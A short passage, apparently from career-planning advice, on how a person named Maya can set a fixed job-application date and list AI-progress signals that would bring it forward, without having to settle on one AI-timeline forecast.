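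He also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits you. Maya could adopt a median of 2038 because it lets her stay at the firm, or just as easily one of 2028 if she wanted to leave. On the page she gave Ruth, she plans to send her first application on 15 January 2030, whatever happens to AI before then. She could also list what would bring that date forward, such as an AI company automating most of its own research, so that she doesn't have to choose a forecast on the day she is deciding whether to resign.
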